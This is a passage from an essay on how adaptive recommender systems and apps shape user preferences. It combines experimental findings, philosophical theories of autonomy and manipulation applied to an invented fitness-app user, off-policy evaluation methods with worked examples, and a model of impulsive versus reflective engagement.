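These averages combine two groups of readers who responded in opposite ways. People who read comics every day gave higher scores when the genres came in blocks, by 0.39 to 0.69 points depending on the genre. Less frequent readers gave higher scores when the genres alternated, by 0.55 to 1.47 points. A system that learned one rule from all readers would therefore serve many of them badly. The subgroups had only 16 to 23 people per sequence, so the exact sizes of these differences are uncertain.

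The researchers picked comics partly because people can read them quickly, and partly because most participants would have no strong preferences about them beforehand. They expected recommendations to have less effect on music, where most people already know what they like. The experiment therefore tested for shifts where they should be easiest to find, so its numbers are a poor guide to how fast a music app could change Ruth's taste. The researchers also acknowledge that differences of up to 1.5 points may count as small. How fresh or tired people were may also have affected the results, because the blocks put each genre at one stage of the half-hour session, while the alternating sequence spread it throughout.

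Of the 74 participants who chose the genre of each comic themselves, 81% said afterwards that the sequence had captured their preferences well, the highest share of any group. Among those who read the genres in blocks, 63% said so. Choosing also seems to have strengthened people's preference for choosing: 72% of those who picked for themselves said they preferred selecting comics to receiving recommendations, compared with 50% in the UCB group. If these exploratory comparisons hold up, making choices during an experience affects how people judge it afterwards.

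After the session, the participants looked at three comics they had read and tried to remember whether they had scored each one five or more. They were right 58% to 77% of the time, depending on the group, compared with 50% for guessing. They were much better at recognising which comics they had read, with about 90% correct or more in every group. If people have trouble remembering whether they liked a comic they read within the past half hour, the score may not have reflected a settled preference.

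### Preferences that form in the answer

Psychologists call a preference constructed when people form it as they are asked about it, from whatever considerations come to mind, instead of recalling one they already had. Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec (2005) demonstrated this with a poetry reading in *Tom Sawyer and the construction of value*. They told 146 students in Berkeley that their professor would soon recite Walt Whitman for 15 minutes. Half first answered whether they would pay $2 to attend, and the other half whether they would attend if paid $2. All then learned that the reading would be free. Of those asked about paying, 35% said they would go, compared with 8% of those asked about being paid.

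The students might have taken the first question as a hint about quality, since people are seldom paid to do something pleasant. To test this, the researchers ran another version in which 81 students first heard a minute of the poetry. The form showed both questions, and students could see that the last digit of their social security number determined which one they answered. The gap remained. After the question about paying, 49% were willing to attend for free, compared with 9% after the question about being paid.

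These results show only what students in a few university classes said they would pay or accept to attend a reading, which the researchers had deliberately made hard to judge. Ariely and colleagues accept that some experiences are clearly good or bad regardless of what people are asked first. Students who thought of the reading as something to buy offered more money for a longer one, while those who thought of it as a chore asked for more money to sit through a longer one. Both groups were consistent once they had started. So when a system that learns from feedback receives consistent answers, they do not show that the preference existed before the first question.

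Elicitation means learning preferences by asking users about them. This is more visible to users than watching how they react to experiments, but Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, conclude from decades of research that elicitation is itself an intervention. People view a medical treatment more favourably when they hear how many patients survive than when they hear how many die, even though the figures are equivalent. The preferences they express also depend on whether they choose between options, rate them or price them. A chatbot developer who collects thumbs-up ratings could therefore get a different picture of the same user from one who asks users to compare two answers.

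Showing people a prediction can have a similar effect. Many recommenders display a predicted score next to each item, and *Is seeing believing?* reports that users tend to rate towards that score whether or not it is accurate. In two of the three laboratory experiments in *Do Recommender Systems Manipulate Consumer Preferences?*, people rated television programmes straight after watching them, and the displayed score anchored their ratings. *Recommender Systems, Ground Truth, and Preference Pollution* (Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues, 2022) calls this unintended link between recommendations and later ratings "preference pollution". The polluted ratings then become training data, so a self-reinforcing loop can start even when the user is free to watch anything.

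In *Inferring trust in recommendation systems from brain, behavioural, and physiological data* (2025), people rated songs after seeing cues from three recommendation systems that differed in accuracy. The cues shifted their ratings, particularly when people trusted the system. People come to trust an accurate system, so it may mislead them more when it is wrong. The changed ratings do not prove that people's enjoyment changed, since some may simply defer to a system that has usually been right.

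*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) examines the ratings that developers use to train chatbots and places people's answers on a spectrum. At one end are answers from people who have no view and respond only because someone asked. Constructed preferences come in the middle because they carry some information about what the person cares about but depend on the context. At the other end are genuine preferences, which tend to stay the same over time and across equivalent wordings, fit with the person's related attitudes and predict what the person does.

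When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the most inconsistent raters from their data, the majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful changed for 18.6% of prompts, and average ratings moved by 13.2 points on a 100-point scale. The removed answers may still have been useful, because a thoughtful person can also change their mind about a hard case. Developers can use the same consistency checks with a single user, for instance by repeating a question a week later in different words. But some consistent answers would still mislead them. If Ruth always takes "helpful" to mean "comforting" and the developer means "informative", she will pass every repeat test while answering a different question from the one the developer meant.

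Weak preferences are the easiest to change. Kanwal and Tran report that people often come to value an option more after choosing it, and that this happens mostly when their initial preferences were weak or uncertain. An adaptive system also has the most reason to explore these preferences. Ruth's reaction to her first fado song, for example, may depend on how the app introduces it.

### Learning, boredom and discovery

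One objection is that most preference shifts are harmless. People grow into new music and tire of old favourites without being manipulated. Such ordinary changes in taste explain much of the evidence at least as well as undue influence does.

Boredom may well explain the lower scores in the comics experiment. Liu and colleagues point out that people rarely read 50 comics in one sitting, and light readers may have had enough of the genre. Boredom pushes people away from what they have just seen, which is the opposite of the drift that Dean and Morgenstern model. It should also wear off. *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (2025) draws on hedonic adaptation, the psychological theory that people return to a baseline after a temporary change. If the theory is right, users could undo much of a recommender's influence by ignoring its suggestions for a while. Dean and Morgenstern include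 no such recovery in their equations, so Ruth's taste would stay where the last album left it, but they suggest adding internal changes of taste as an extension.

Learning is different because it lasts. After ten jazz albums, Ruth may be able to follow a solo that sounded like noise to her in the first week. She might well regard her new taste as an improvement, as she might if a friend had lent her the records. But a later test would also find her liking jazz more if the app had worn down her resistance by hiding everything else. The fact that the change lasted therefore does not show whether it came from education or undue influence. To tell which, we need to know how it came about, including what else she could have played.

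An apparent shift in preferences may also mean that the system has found a taste the user already had. Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026), in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, interpret a large experiment on a short-video platform in this way. To reduce late-night use, the platform boosted videos in which celebrities urged viewers to go to sleep, showing the boost between 1 and 5 a.m. to a randomly assigned group of users. In that group, late-night use rose by 14.75% and overall use by 2.18%, and the effects lasted for weeks after the campaign ended.

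Luo and colleagues argue that the recommender had been showing some users too little celebrity content to detect that they liked it. The campaign forced it to explore, users responded, and the algorithm kept recommending related videos after the boost ended. On this account, users' tastes stayed the same, and the lasting change was in the feed and in the system's estimate of its users.

This is plausible, and a lasting change in behaviour does not always reflect a change in preference. But viewing could also have been higher after the campaign because the videos had helped to create the taste. Even if the taste was there all along, the outcome may still have been harmful, because people who had received reminders to sleep spent more of the night watching videos.

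The objection therefore weakens the case that these experiments show harm, but it does not show that tastes are fixed. A user model goes out of date whether its user has become bored, learned something or given in to pressure. Finding that a shift occurred does not settle whether it was wrong, which is a question about autonomy.

A better experiment could rule out some explanations. Researchers could randomly assign new listeners to an adaptive app or to a varied selection that ignores their responses, and stop both after three months. A month later, everyone would choose freely from the same full catalogue, without recommendations or predicted scores. If both groups chose alike, boredom or a lack of options could explain any earlier differences. If they still chose differently, the adaptive app would have had a lasting effect on their choices. Neither earlier study can provide this comparison,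 because the comics experiment ended within half an hour, and Luo and colleagues followed people for weeks while the feed kept adapting.

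## When influence on a user undermines autonomy

Philosophers disagree about what makes a preference a person's own, and an invented case shows where their theories differ. Suppose Ruth installs a fitness app because she wants to run three times a week. The company does not know what motivates people like her to go running, so it runs an experiment. Whenever a user misses a planned run, the app randomly sends either "There's still time for a run before nine" or "You promised yourself. Now you've let yourself down again." It then records whether the user goes running that evening. The terms of use, which hardly anyone reads, mention that the company tests its messages.

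Ruth gets the second message, feels guilty and runs in the rain. After a few weeks the app has classified her in its user model as someone who responds to guilt, and it rarely sends her anything else. By spring she is running three times a week, and she doesn't know there was an experiment.

### Endorsing what moves you

One family of theories bases autonomy on whether people endorse the motives they act on. These theories go back to Frankfurt (1971), whose *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* distinguishes first-order desires to do things from second-order desires to have or lack other desires. Someone who wants their desire to concentrate on work to prevail over their other desires has what Frankfurt calls a second-order volition. On this account, people have free will when they are free to have the will they want.

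Frankfurt compares three drug addicts whose cravings are equally irresistible. The unwilling addict hates his craving and fights it. The "wanton" does not care which of his desires he acts on. The willing addict is delighted with his craving and would try to restore it if it faded. His will is not free, because he would act on the craving whatever he thought of it, but Frankfurt holds that he still takes the drug freely, since he has made the desire his own.

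Ruth could resemble any of them. If she wants her desire to run to outweigh her desire to stay in, and the message makes it do so, she ends up with the will she wants. If she runs only to relieve the guilt, and hates being moved by guilt, she is closer to the unwilling addict, and the company has made her less free. She may also never have thought about it, and most people probably don't think about their notifications this way. Then she lacks free will about her running "by default", as Frankfurt puts it, but the company is not the reason.

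In Frankfurt's theory, whether a person acts freely depends only on how her desires fit together when she acts, so the theory permits any influence that leaves the user with a motive she endorses. Frankfurt accepts this consequence. In a footnote, he imagines that somebody deliberately made the willing addict an addict, and concludes that the addict and the person who addicted him may both be fully responsible for the drug-taking, just as two people who flick two switches at the same moment may each be fully responsible for turning on a light. By this reasoning, we could hold the company responsible for Ruth's runs, but we couldn't say that its influence made her run less freely.

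The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003) sets out a regress that the theory also faces. If manipulation can taint a first-order desire, it can taint the second-order desire that endorses the first, and then a third-order desire would have to check the second. Frankfurt answers that a decisive commitment ends the series, because the person sees no further question to ask. But a long enough run of messages about promises and self-respect might produce that commitment too.

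In *The Concept of Autonomy*, Dworkin (1981) tries to block this by adding procedural constraints on how people come to identify with their motives. In his later wording, quoted in Vice's *Personal Autonomy* (1999), no influence may make that process alien to the person. Dworkin could then object if the app had worn down Ruth's judgement along with her resistance, so that she came to believe she deserved the messages. He would have little objection to a single message that she could think over and dismiss.

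It is hard to say which influences are alien without already knowing which ones undermine autonomy. Vice argues that people can meet both of Dworkin's conditions and still not be autonomous. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy*, Dworkin later stopped requiring people to identify with their desires and instead required that they be able to ask whether they do. Ruth can ask this, but she doesn't know that the app keeps using guilt because it works on her, and that fact matters to her answer.

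### How the desire arose

John Christman's theory of autonomy also considers the person's history. Quante (2012) considers this a crucial advance on Frankfurt and Dworkin in *Autonomous by default*. Under one condition in Christman's 1991 version, which Mele (1993) quotes in *History and Personal Autonomy*, a person is autonomous with respect to a desire only if they did not resist its development while paying attention to it, or would not have resisted if they had paid attention.

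In a later version, from Christman's *Autonomy, Self-Knowledge, and Liberal Legitimacy*, a person is not autonomous with respect to a trait if they would feel deeply alienated from it when reflecting on it in light of how it came about. Alienation here means wanting to reject the trait and resist its effects, as if it were an outside force. Christman's example is a revolutionary who has suppressed the memory of being kidnapped and tortured. She is not autonomous with respect to her devotion to the cause if she would disown it on discovering that the kidnapping and torture were its only source.

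The two versions seem to disagree about Ruth. Had she watched the process at the time, she might well have switched the messages off, in which case she fails the 1991 condition. But if she learns in spring how her habit began, she will probably be annoyed with the company but keep running. Christman's later test concerns a person's attitude to the trait given its history, not their attitude to the history itself. Someone can think their upbringing was too strict and still accept the character it gave them. On the later version, then, Ruth's running is autonomous and the app has not undermined that autonomy.

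Another user, Daniel, gets the same messages and starts to dread rest days. If he found out that his dread came from a test of which wording worked best, he would want to get rid of it, so Christman's theory counts it as a loss of autonomy. Christman also requires that people be able to change the traits they feel alienated from. Daniel can easily delete the app, but he may still dread rest days afterwards.

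The reflection must itself be free of anything that guarantees its result, such as drugs, intimidation or an education that leaves little room for questions. A few text messages are far from guaranteeing a result. A chatbot coach that sent Ruth the messages and also discussed them with her every evening might come closer, because it would help supply the thoughts she used to judge it.

Ruth and Daniel differ in what each would think if they knew how they had been influenced, but a company can't observe this hypothetical reflection. Its records show only that both ran more. Asking them could also change their answers. In Christman's example, a woman tells her partner that she has been reconsidering her commitment to the relationship. Even if she has decided to stay, the announcement may shake them both. Telling Ruth where her habit came from might similarly weaken a habit she values.

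### Options and independence

In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), Joseph Raz argues that an autonomous life requires suitable mental abilities, an adequate range of options, and independence from coercion and manipulation. He imagines a man stuck in a pit who has food but can make only trivial decisions, such as when to eat it, and a woman on an island whose every decision is about escaping a predator. Both make choices, but neither has an adequate range of options.

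Ruth's options seem adequate. She can stay at home, run without the app or delete it. That would begin to change if the app messaged her every ten minutes until she went out, because then, like the woman on the island, she could think about little else.

Independence is the harder condition. Raz distinguishes coercion, which reduces a person's options, from manipulation, which leaves the options unchanged but perverts how the person makes decisions or forms preferences. If the company perverted Ruth's decision-making in winter, her approval in spring would not undo that. Raz can therefore criticise the company even if Ruth is happy with the result, whereas Frankfurt cannot object on the ground that she lacks freedom.

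But we need a standard for what counts as perverting a decision, and guilt is not always a distortion. A person who has broken a promise has a reason to feel guilty, and a friend may rightly remind them of it, though it is debatable whether a missed run breaks a promise. A standard can also demand too much independence. People do hire harsh personal trainers, and most of them do so knowingly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports the objection that overly demanding theories favour certain ways of life, because they deny that anyone could autonomously choose to live under another person's direction.

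### Hidden influence and weak points

Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019) define online manipulation as hidden influence on someone's decisions that targets and exploits their weaknesses as decision-makers. They distinguish it from persuasion, which gives people reasons openly, and coercion, which leaves them no acceptable alternative. On their view, manipulation steers people without their realising it, so they may act for reasons that are not their own.

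The guilt messages fit the definition only in part. Ruth reads the message and feels its effect, but she cannot see that the app picked it at random, or that the app later keeps choosing guilt because of how she reacted. The definition therefore applies better to the later weeks than to the first evening, when the company did not yet know she had this weakness. The definition would permit a message that came with a frank explanation of why the app had sent it.

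That seems too generous. When a father tells his daughter that he will just spend Sunday alone, she knows what he is doing, and it may still be manipulative. Guilt trips often work even when people recognise them. *Autonomy by Design* (Buijsman, Carter and Bermúdez, 2025) notes that Klenk's account of manipulation emphasises the manipulator's carelessness instead. That describes the problem with the fitness app well. The company checks whether guilt gets people running, but not whether they have any reason to feel guilty. Somebody who missed a run because her mother was in hospital gets the same message as somebody who was watching television.

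Both definitions leave open who is vulnerable and when. Xu, Ji and colleagues (2026) argue in *Situating Vulnerability* that developers should look at a person's situation rather than treat vulnerability as a fixed feature of certain groups. The situation includes the person's condition, the subject of the conversation, how the relationship is developing and the setting. Someone may become vulnerable after a diagnosis or a divorce, and someone who is hard to mislead about facts may still be very vulnerable to emotional attachment. The paper is about chatbots, whose users reveal a lot about their situation in conversation. A fitness app that records only runs has much less information about its users' situations, and an experiment that assigns guilt-inducing messages at random will send some to people when they are especially vulnerable.

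Xu and colleagues also discuss pathogenic vulnerability, which is vulnerability that an attempt to help creates or makes worse. Daniel's dread of rest days is an example, because the messages produced it without anyone exploiting a weakness he already had.

### When the user approves of the change

Suppose that in spring the company tells Ruth everything, and she replies that she is glad it happened. A person's considered approval is normally the best evidence that nobody has wronged them, but Ruth's approval may itself be an effect of the messages.

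Philosophers test this worry with more extreme cases. *Carving a Life from Legacy* (Cyr, 2018) adapts one from Mele about Beth, a kind woman who spent years overcoming a cruel streak. While she sleeps, psychologists erase her values and implant those of Chuck, who enjoys cruelty and has trained himself out of any doubts about it. Beth wakes up wanting to kill her neighbour. The desire surprises her, but she thinks it over, finds that it fits everything she now values, and acts on it wholeheartedly. She meets Frankfurt's conditions, yet many people find it hard to believe that she acts freely.

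Cyr defends Frankfurt by pointing out that nobody controls the character they start life with, so no one could have free will if it required that control. In a short story by Greg Egan, a man with brain damage receives an implant based on the brains of 4,000 dead men and uses it to set his own tastes, including whom to love. He worries that his choices are artificial, then reflects that everyone's tastes come from ancestors and accidents.

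This shows that approval can count even when other people shaped the person who gives it, but not that it always counts. A small child has no settled values for its parents to override, whereas the psychologists destroyed values that Beth had worked for. Ruth is much closer to an ordinary learner than to Beth, since she wanted to run before the first message arrived. Her case would be more like Beth's if the app replaced aims she already had.

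Jon Elster's *Sour Grapes* (1983) describes a less obvious threat to autonomy. People sometimes stop wanting what they cannot have, through a process they neither choose nor notice. Elster calls the result an adaptive preference and illustrates it with the fable of the fox who decides that the grapes he cannot reach are sour. He contrasts this process with deliberate character planning, in which people set out to change their own desires, and with learning from experience.

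Suppose Ruth also used to swim, but the app counts only runs, so it sends her a guilt message every evening she spends at the pool. After some months she says that swimming bores her. She may have learned that she prefers running, or her boredom with swimming may be sour grapes. Elster's test is whether the preference reverses when the option comes back. If the app starts to count swims and Ruth returns to the pool within a week, her boredom was probably an adaptation. The test is less informative if she keeps running, because habits formed through guilt can outlast the guilt.

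Franklin and colleagues report a related argument by Colburn, who objects to covert ways of changing preferences because people then cannot correctly understand why they have the preferences they do. On this view, manipulation and induced addiction are unacceptable, while learning and character planning are fine. Ruth's case is mixed because signing up was character planning, but the company then added a method she did not know about.

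Asking people beforehand may not settle the matter when the change is large. L. A. Paul's *Transformative Experience* (2014) explains why. Some experiences teach people something they could not have known without having them, and some also change what people care about most. Paul's best-known example is the choice to become a vampire. Vampires all say they love it, but a human cannot know what it would be like, and the vampire who would later approve does not have the human's values. Having a child can be similar. Taking up running is a much smaller change, but Ruth on her sofa in January still cannot know what it is like to feel restless without a run.

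Paul and Sunstein applied this problem to policy in 2019. Supporters of nudges, which steer people's choices without forbidding anything or significantly changing the costs, usually say that a good nudge makes people better off "as judged by themselves". This standard becomes ambiguous when the nudge changes the person judging. Suppose Ruth becomes a runner if she gets the guilt messages, and otherwise joins a choir on the evenings she would have spent running. She would be glad of either life once she was living it, so the company cannot use her approval to choose which message to send. It could use her preferences in January, those in June or some mixture of the two, and researchers have formulated that choice as a mathematical problem.

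Measuring autonomy has the same difficulty. Varshney recommends the Index of Autonomous Functioning, a psychological questionnaire about whether people's actions fit who they are, how interested they are in their own experience, and how easily others control them. Researchers could compare the average scores of a system's users and non-users. This would detect pressure that users feel and resent, but it could miss the influence on a user who had fully absorbed the system's outlook, because she could report that her actions fit her values perfectly.

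Ruth's approval still carries some weight. It counts for more if she knows how the change came about, and if she could easily stop and see whether she misses it. It also counts for more if she asked for this kind of change, as she did with running but not with giving up swimming.

People's preferences about their own preferences may also help. Franklin and colleagues distinguish meta-preferences, which concern what a person's preferences are or will be, from preference-change preferences, which concern how those preferences form. They argue that any ethics of preference change needs meta-preferences, but that the method matters too, because a good result does not always justify how it came about. Questions about the method are easier to answer in advance than questions about the result. Ruth cannot know in January what it would be like to love running, but she has felt guilt before, so she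 can know whether she minds being guilt-tripped. But Franklin and colleagues warn that a weak meta-preference should not automatically override something the person strongly wants, and the same seems true of a mild dislike of guilt trips.

### If every design influences people

A company might reply that it cannot help influencing Ruth. The app must either send her a message or not, and silence may also affect whether she runs. In Thaler and Sunstein's example, a cafeteria has to put its food in some order, and people take more of what they see first. Franklin and colleagues call the surroundings in which people behave their choice architecture, and nobody can offer a choice without one. On this argument, if influence is unavoidable, it cannot be wrong in itself, and all that matters is whether it does people good.

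The argument refutes the demand that designers leave users exactly as they were, but it does not follow that all influences are equally acceptable. People must say something to a grieving friend, but that does not make every remark acceptable. The fitness app differs from the cafeteria in at least its targeting, opacity and purpose.

Suppose that guilt makes 20% of people run more, makes another 20% run less by the same amount, and does not affect the rest. A guilt-inducing poster on a gym wall would not change the total amount of running. An app that tests each user can find the first group and send guilt-inducing messages only to them. Its influence is stronger because it focuses on the people least able to resist it. Everyone at the gym can also see the poster and complain about it, while each user of the app sees only her own messages. Targeting makes other faults more serious, though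 it is not wrong in itself, since a good teacher also adapts to each pupil.

The app's opacity is partly a choice, since its designers could add a line saying, "We send you this kind of message because it has got you running before." Varshney notes that in biomedical ethics, respect for autonomy includes a positive duty to disclose information that helps people decide. The extra line might make the message less effective, which would mean that the message had worked partly because Ruth did not know why it was chosen.

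Franklin and colleagues address purpose by citing Thaler's distinction between nudges, which make it easier for people to do what is good for them, and "sludge", which serves the designer's interests. One way to tell them apart is to ask what the company would do if guilt no longer got people to exercise but still got them to renew their subscriptions. Franklin and colleagues also cite Sunstein's test, under which an influence is manipulative if it does not engage people's capacity for reflective choice. A company that sincerely cares about Ruth's health could pass the first test but fail the second.

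Purpose is also hard to identify when a system learns by itself. If engineers reward an algorithm for every completed run and let it write its own messages, it may learn to make users feel guilty without any employee having chosen that tactic. If manipulation requires an intention to exploit Ruth's weakness, there would then be no manipulator. Klenk's emphasis on carelessness fits this case better, because the company still released a system without checking how it got its results.

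### Autonomy within one part of life

Ruth may lose some control over her exercise but none over her work or friendships. Buijsman and colleagues study domain-specific autonomy, the capacity to govern oneself within a particular area of skill or activity. They write mainly about professionals who use AI to support their decisions, but the two components they examine also apply to Ruth. Competence is the ability to make informed judgements in the domain, and authenticity means that the values behind those judgements are one's own.

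People can lose competence by relying on help. In one study that Buijsman and colleagues describe, students gave better feedback on each other's work when an AI tool prompted them. When the tool was gone, their comments became shorter and more generic. Some users of the companion chatbot Replika have reported that they could no longer go for a walk without it. An app that supplies all of Ruth's motivation might likewise leave her unable to get herself out of the door. It would still be a success by its own measure for as long as she kept using it.

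Buijsman and colleagues do not think that every such loss matters. A programmer who forgets how to write certain code by hand may still produce better software with an AI assistant, which is a goal that matters more to them. Ruth can reasonably rely on an app to prompt her if she only wants to be fit, but if she took up running to become more self-disciplined, the app is keeping her from developing that discipline.

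Buijsman and colleagues worry more about authenticity. They propose a minimal condition, because philosophers have not agreed on what makes a change of values authentic. The person must at least be able to become aware of the change, since otherwise they cannot judge whether it fits who they are. Ruth can easily see that she runs more, but she may not notice that she has also started to think less of people who skip exercise.

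Buijsman and colleagues so far have limited evidence that such changes go unnoticed and accumulate. They cite an experiment by Vicente and Matute in which people classified medical images with the help of a biased AI system, then kept making errors in the same direction in a second task without it. The effect lasted, but a habit of judgement in one task is quite different from a change in what people value. Buijsman and colleagues themselves present the gradual takeover of values as a hypothesis.

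Awareness is not enough either, since Beth noticed her murderous desire as soon as she woke up and still endorsed it. The condition is most useful for ruling out the worst designs. Buijsman and colleagues argue that manipulating someone's values is more serious than manipulating a single act, because people can often regain a lost skill by going without the system for a while, whereas someone whose values have changed may see nothing to repair.

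### Testing people to learn about them

On the first evening, the company was testing whether guilt works, not trying to get Ruth in particular to run. It chose her message at random, so she could have received the friendly reminder instead. One might think the company therefore wronged her twice, first by using guilt and again by using her as a source of information.

This is hard to accept as a general rule, because the users who got the friendly reminder were as much a part of the experiment as Ruth. Their message was harmless, and the company could have sent it to everyone. None of the theories above suggests that it made them less autonomous. If testing were wrong in itself, the company would have wronged these users too, and a teacher who tries out two ways of explaining fractions would wrong her students.

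Testing can reduce the harm done by guilt-inducing messages. Suppose one company tests such a message against a friendly reminder, while a rival whose founder is convinced that guilt works sends it to every user for years without checking. The company that tests exposes half of its users for a few weeks and may then discover that the reminder works just as well. It would be strange to condemn that company for its experiment and excuse its rival. Choosing at random between two acceptable messages is no worse than choosing on a hunch, and people who receive an unacceptable message have a complaint whether or not anyone is collecting data.

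The testing can still be wrong in itself. Suppose a third user, Amira, ignores the guilt message. Her desires, options and decision are the same as before, so nothing wrong has happened according to theories that look for a change in her autonomy. But the company was checking whether it could influence her by making her feel bad, without caring whether she deserved to. The attempt was disrespectful even though it failed. In Kant's moral philosophy, people owe each other respect because they are capable of self-government, and someone can fail to show that respect without doing any damage.

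A test can also burden one person for the benefit of others. The company will use what it learned from Ruth's bad evening mainly on later users. Raghavan and colleagues describe this burden in bandit algorithms, and it is heavier when the test involves guilt instead of an unfamiliar song. How far Ruth's agreement would make this burden acceptable is a question about informed consent.

The purpose of an experiment also matters. Testing whether Ruth prefers to run in the morning or the evening helps the company fit her plans, whereas testing whether she gives in to guilt shows it how it could get around them. The second result also stays in her user model after the test, and the company could use it next year to stop her from cancelling her subscription.

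## Whether data gathered without intervening are enough

A company that did not want to experiment on Ruth could try to learn about her from passive data, which are records of what users do when the system has not chosen what to show them for the purpose of learning about them. It could use her searches, old logs or data from other users. It could also show everyone an even-handed selection for an initial period, although that already comes close to an experiment.

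### What people look for themselves

When Ruth searches the music app for a pianist by name, she reveals a taste that the home screen did not prompt at that moment. She had to know what she wanted and make a small effort to get it, so a search is better evidence of a preference than playing whatever came first. From a few months of searches, the app could learn who her favourite artists are and when she likes to hear them.

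Ruth's searches would not show how she would respond to fado, because people cannot search for music they have never heard of. To infer preferences from searches, developers have to assume that users know the alternatives, can reach them about equally easily, and came up with the search themselves. Ruth may be looking for a pianist whom the app recommended last month, in which case her free choice partly reflects an earlier intervention. Zielnicki and colleagues stress that anyone who estimates preferences from choices has to account for the influence of recommendations.

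A system can learn more by watching a person across many activities. *Behavior Latticing* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes software that takes screenshots of someone's computer use over several days and uses them to infer motives that connect separate actions. For example, if a student hands her homework to a chatbot but also reads about research careers, the software might infer that she wants to learn the subject but has too many commitments. On a scale from −3 to 3, raters gave these inferences a higher average score for depth than those of an earlier method (1.17 compared with −0.37), but a lower one for accuracy (1.30 compared with 1.72). An AI agent then acted on such inferences for 12 people, each observed for at least four days. Its actions addressed their underlying needs significantly better than the comparison actions did.

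This result is promising for passive learning, but the group was small, and an account of someone's motives can seem plausible without being right. The result also required days of screenshots.

### Old logs and the overlap condition

Off-policy evaluation is a way of using old logs to estimate how well a different system would have done. Its basic tool, inverse propensity weighting, gives more weight to events that the new system would produce more often than the old one did. Sachdeva, Su and Joachims (2020), in *Off-policy Bandits with Deficient Support*, write the estimate as

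(1/n) Σᵢ [π(yᵢ|xᵢ) / π₀(yᵢ|xᵢ)] rᵢ.

Here n is the number of logged events, xᵢ is the situation, yᵢ is what the system showed and rᵢ is the user's response. The old system showed that item in that situation with probability π₀, and the new system would show it with probability π.

Suppose the music app has a log of 10,000 plays, in which it randomly picked folk 1% of the time and jazz 99% of the time. Listeners enjoyed 70 of the 100 folk songs and 5,940 of the 9,900 jazz tracks. The company is considering a system that would play each genre half the time. Each folk play gets a weight of 0.5/0.01 = 50, and each jazz play gets a weight of 0.5/0.99, or about 0.505. The estimate is (70 × 50 + 5,940 × 0.505) / 10,000 = 0.65, so listeners would enjoy about 65% of songs, compared with 60% under the old system.

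This method gives the right answer on average, but here it relies heavily on a hundred folk songs. One more enjoyed folk song would raise the estimate by half a percentage point, about a hundred times as much as one more enjoyed jazz track. The margin of error is roughly eight points either way, so the estimate does not establish that the new system would be better. (With only two genres, an analyst could average each one separately and roughly halve the error. The weights are more useful when the old system's probabilities varied with the listener and the time of day.)

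If the app never played folk, no weighting can correct the estimate. All 10,000 plays are jazz, each has a weight of 0.5, and the estimate comes to 0.30. The formula treats the folk half of the new playlist as if nobody would enjoy any of it, and a million more jazz plays would make the estimate more precise without correcting this error. Missing data can also make a system look too good. If the company scores a skipped song as −1 and an enjoyed song as 0, a system that played only folk would get an estimate of 0, a perfect score, because the log contains no folk plays. Sachdeva and colleagues prove that an algorithm trained on such logs can choose a far worse system than the best one available, even with unlimited data.

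The condition that rules this out is called overlap, or full support. The old system must have had some chance of showing each item in every situation where the new system might show it. If the old system played folk songs only on Sunday mornings, its data provide no overlap for playing them on Friday nights. A recommender that always shows the highest-scoring item provides no overlap for the alternatives, however long it has been running.

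Logs from several systems can sometimes supply data that one system's log lacks. *Counterfactual Learning with General Data-generating Policies* (2022) describes an approach that treats a sequence of changing systems as one system with full support. If the app played only jazz in March and only folk in April, the combined log covers both. The analyst must then assume that listeners were the same in both months, which is risky if a month of jazz changed their taste.

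Sachdeva and colleagues examine three ways to handle missing overlap. A company can forbid the new system to show anything the old one never showed, but then Ruth will never hear folk. It can fill the gaps with predictions, for instance by assuming that people respond to folk as they do to acoustic country music, but the estimate then depends on how accurate that assumption is. Or it can consider only new systems that rarely show unlogged items. This third method worked particularly well in their tests, although it keeps the company close to what it already does. *Combining Online Learning and Offline Learning for Contextual Bandits with Deficient Support* (Tran-The, Gupta and colleagues, 2021) proposes a hybrid that uses logs for the options they cover and explores only the others.

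The most useful logs come from systems designed with later analysis in mind. In *Logging Policy Design for Off-Policy Evaluation*, Douglas, Persson and Provost (2026) simulated a catalogue of 10,000 items and used logs from two old systems to evaluate a new one that would recommend the ten best items. One old system had picked at random from the whole catalogue, and the other had picked at random from the ten items that looked best on rough estimates. A thousand observations from the second gave as accurate an evaluation as 100,000 from the first. The second system also gave users better recommendations while it collected the data, but its log would be of little use for evaluating a system that recommended other items. Douglas and colleagues show that when designers know neither which system they will want to evaluate nor what users like, picking uniformly at random is the safest choice in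 the worst case.

A log with good overlap is therefore often a record of past exploration. Analysing it imposes nothing on current users, but earlier users had to be given random picks to produce it.

### What choices leave out

Even a complete record of what people chose would not reveal what they value. In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) compare a platform to a party host who sees a guest empty a bowl of crisps. The guest may want more, or may hope the host will move the bowl out of reach. If the bowl had held salad, the host could be more confident that the guest would welcome a refill.

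The researchers model a user as two selves. The impulsive self goes on to the next item whenever the current one appeals to it. Otherwise, the reflective self decides whether to stay. The researchers treat the reflective self's preferences as the user's real ones. The platform in the model aims to make users happy but observes only how long they stay.

Suppose that Ruth's reflective self wants to watch ten short videos on average. Each of those is worth 2 units to her, later ones are worth nothing, and every video takes time worth 1 unit to her elsewhere. If half of the videos trigger her impulsive self, she watches one unwanted video on average before she stops. She then watches 11 videos, and the session is worth 20 − 11 = 9. If the platform switches to videos that trigger the impulse nine times out of ten, she watches nine unwanted ones on average. The session grows to 19 videos, and its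 value falls to 20 − 19 = 1.

Suppose instead that the platform finds better videos, so that Ruth wants to watch 18, and the impulse stays at one half. Her sessions again average 19 videos, but an average session is now worth 36 − 19 = 17. If the platform raises the impulse to 95% without improving the videos, an average session lasts 29 videos and is worth −9. Ruth's reflective self can foresee this and deletes the app, so engagement rises steadily and then suddenly drops to zero.

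The numbers are invented and real people do not divide neatly into two selves, but the problem remains without these simplifications. Habit and limited options can also make people's choices differ from their values. Ruth may play the same album every morning because it is the last one she opened, or watch a dubbed film because the service has no subtitled version. A randomised test that measured only behaviour would not solve the problem either, because it would show the same increase for both new versions of the video platform, from 11 videos per session to 19.

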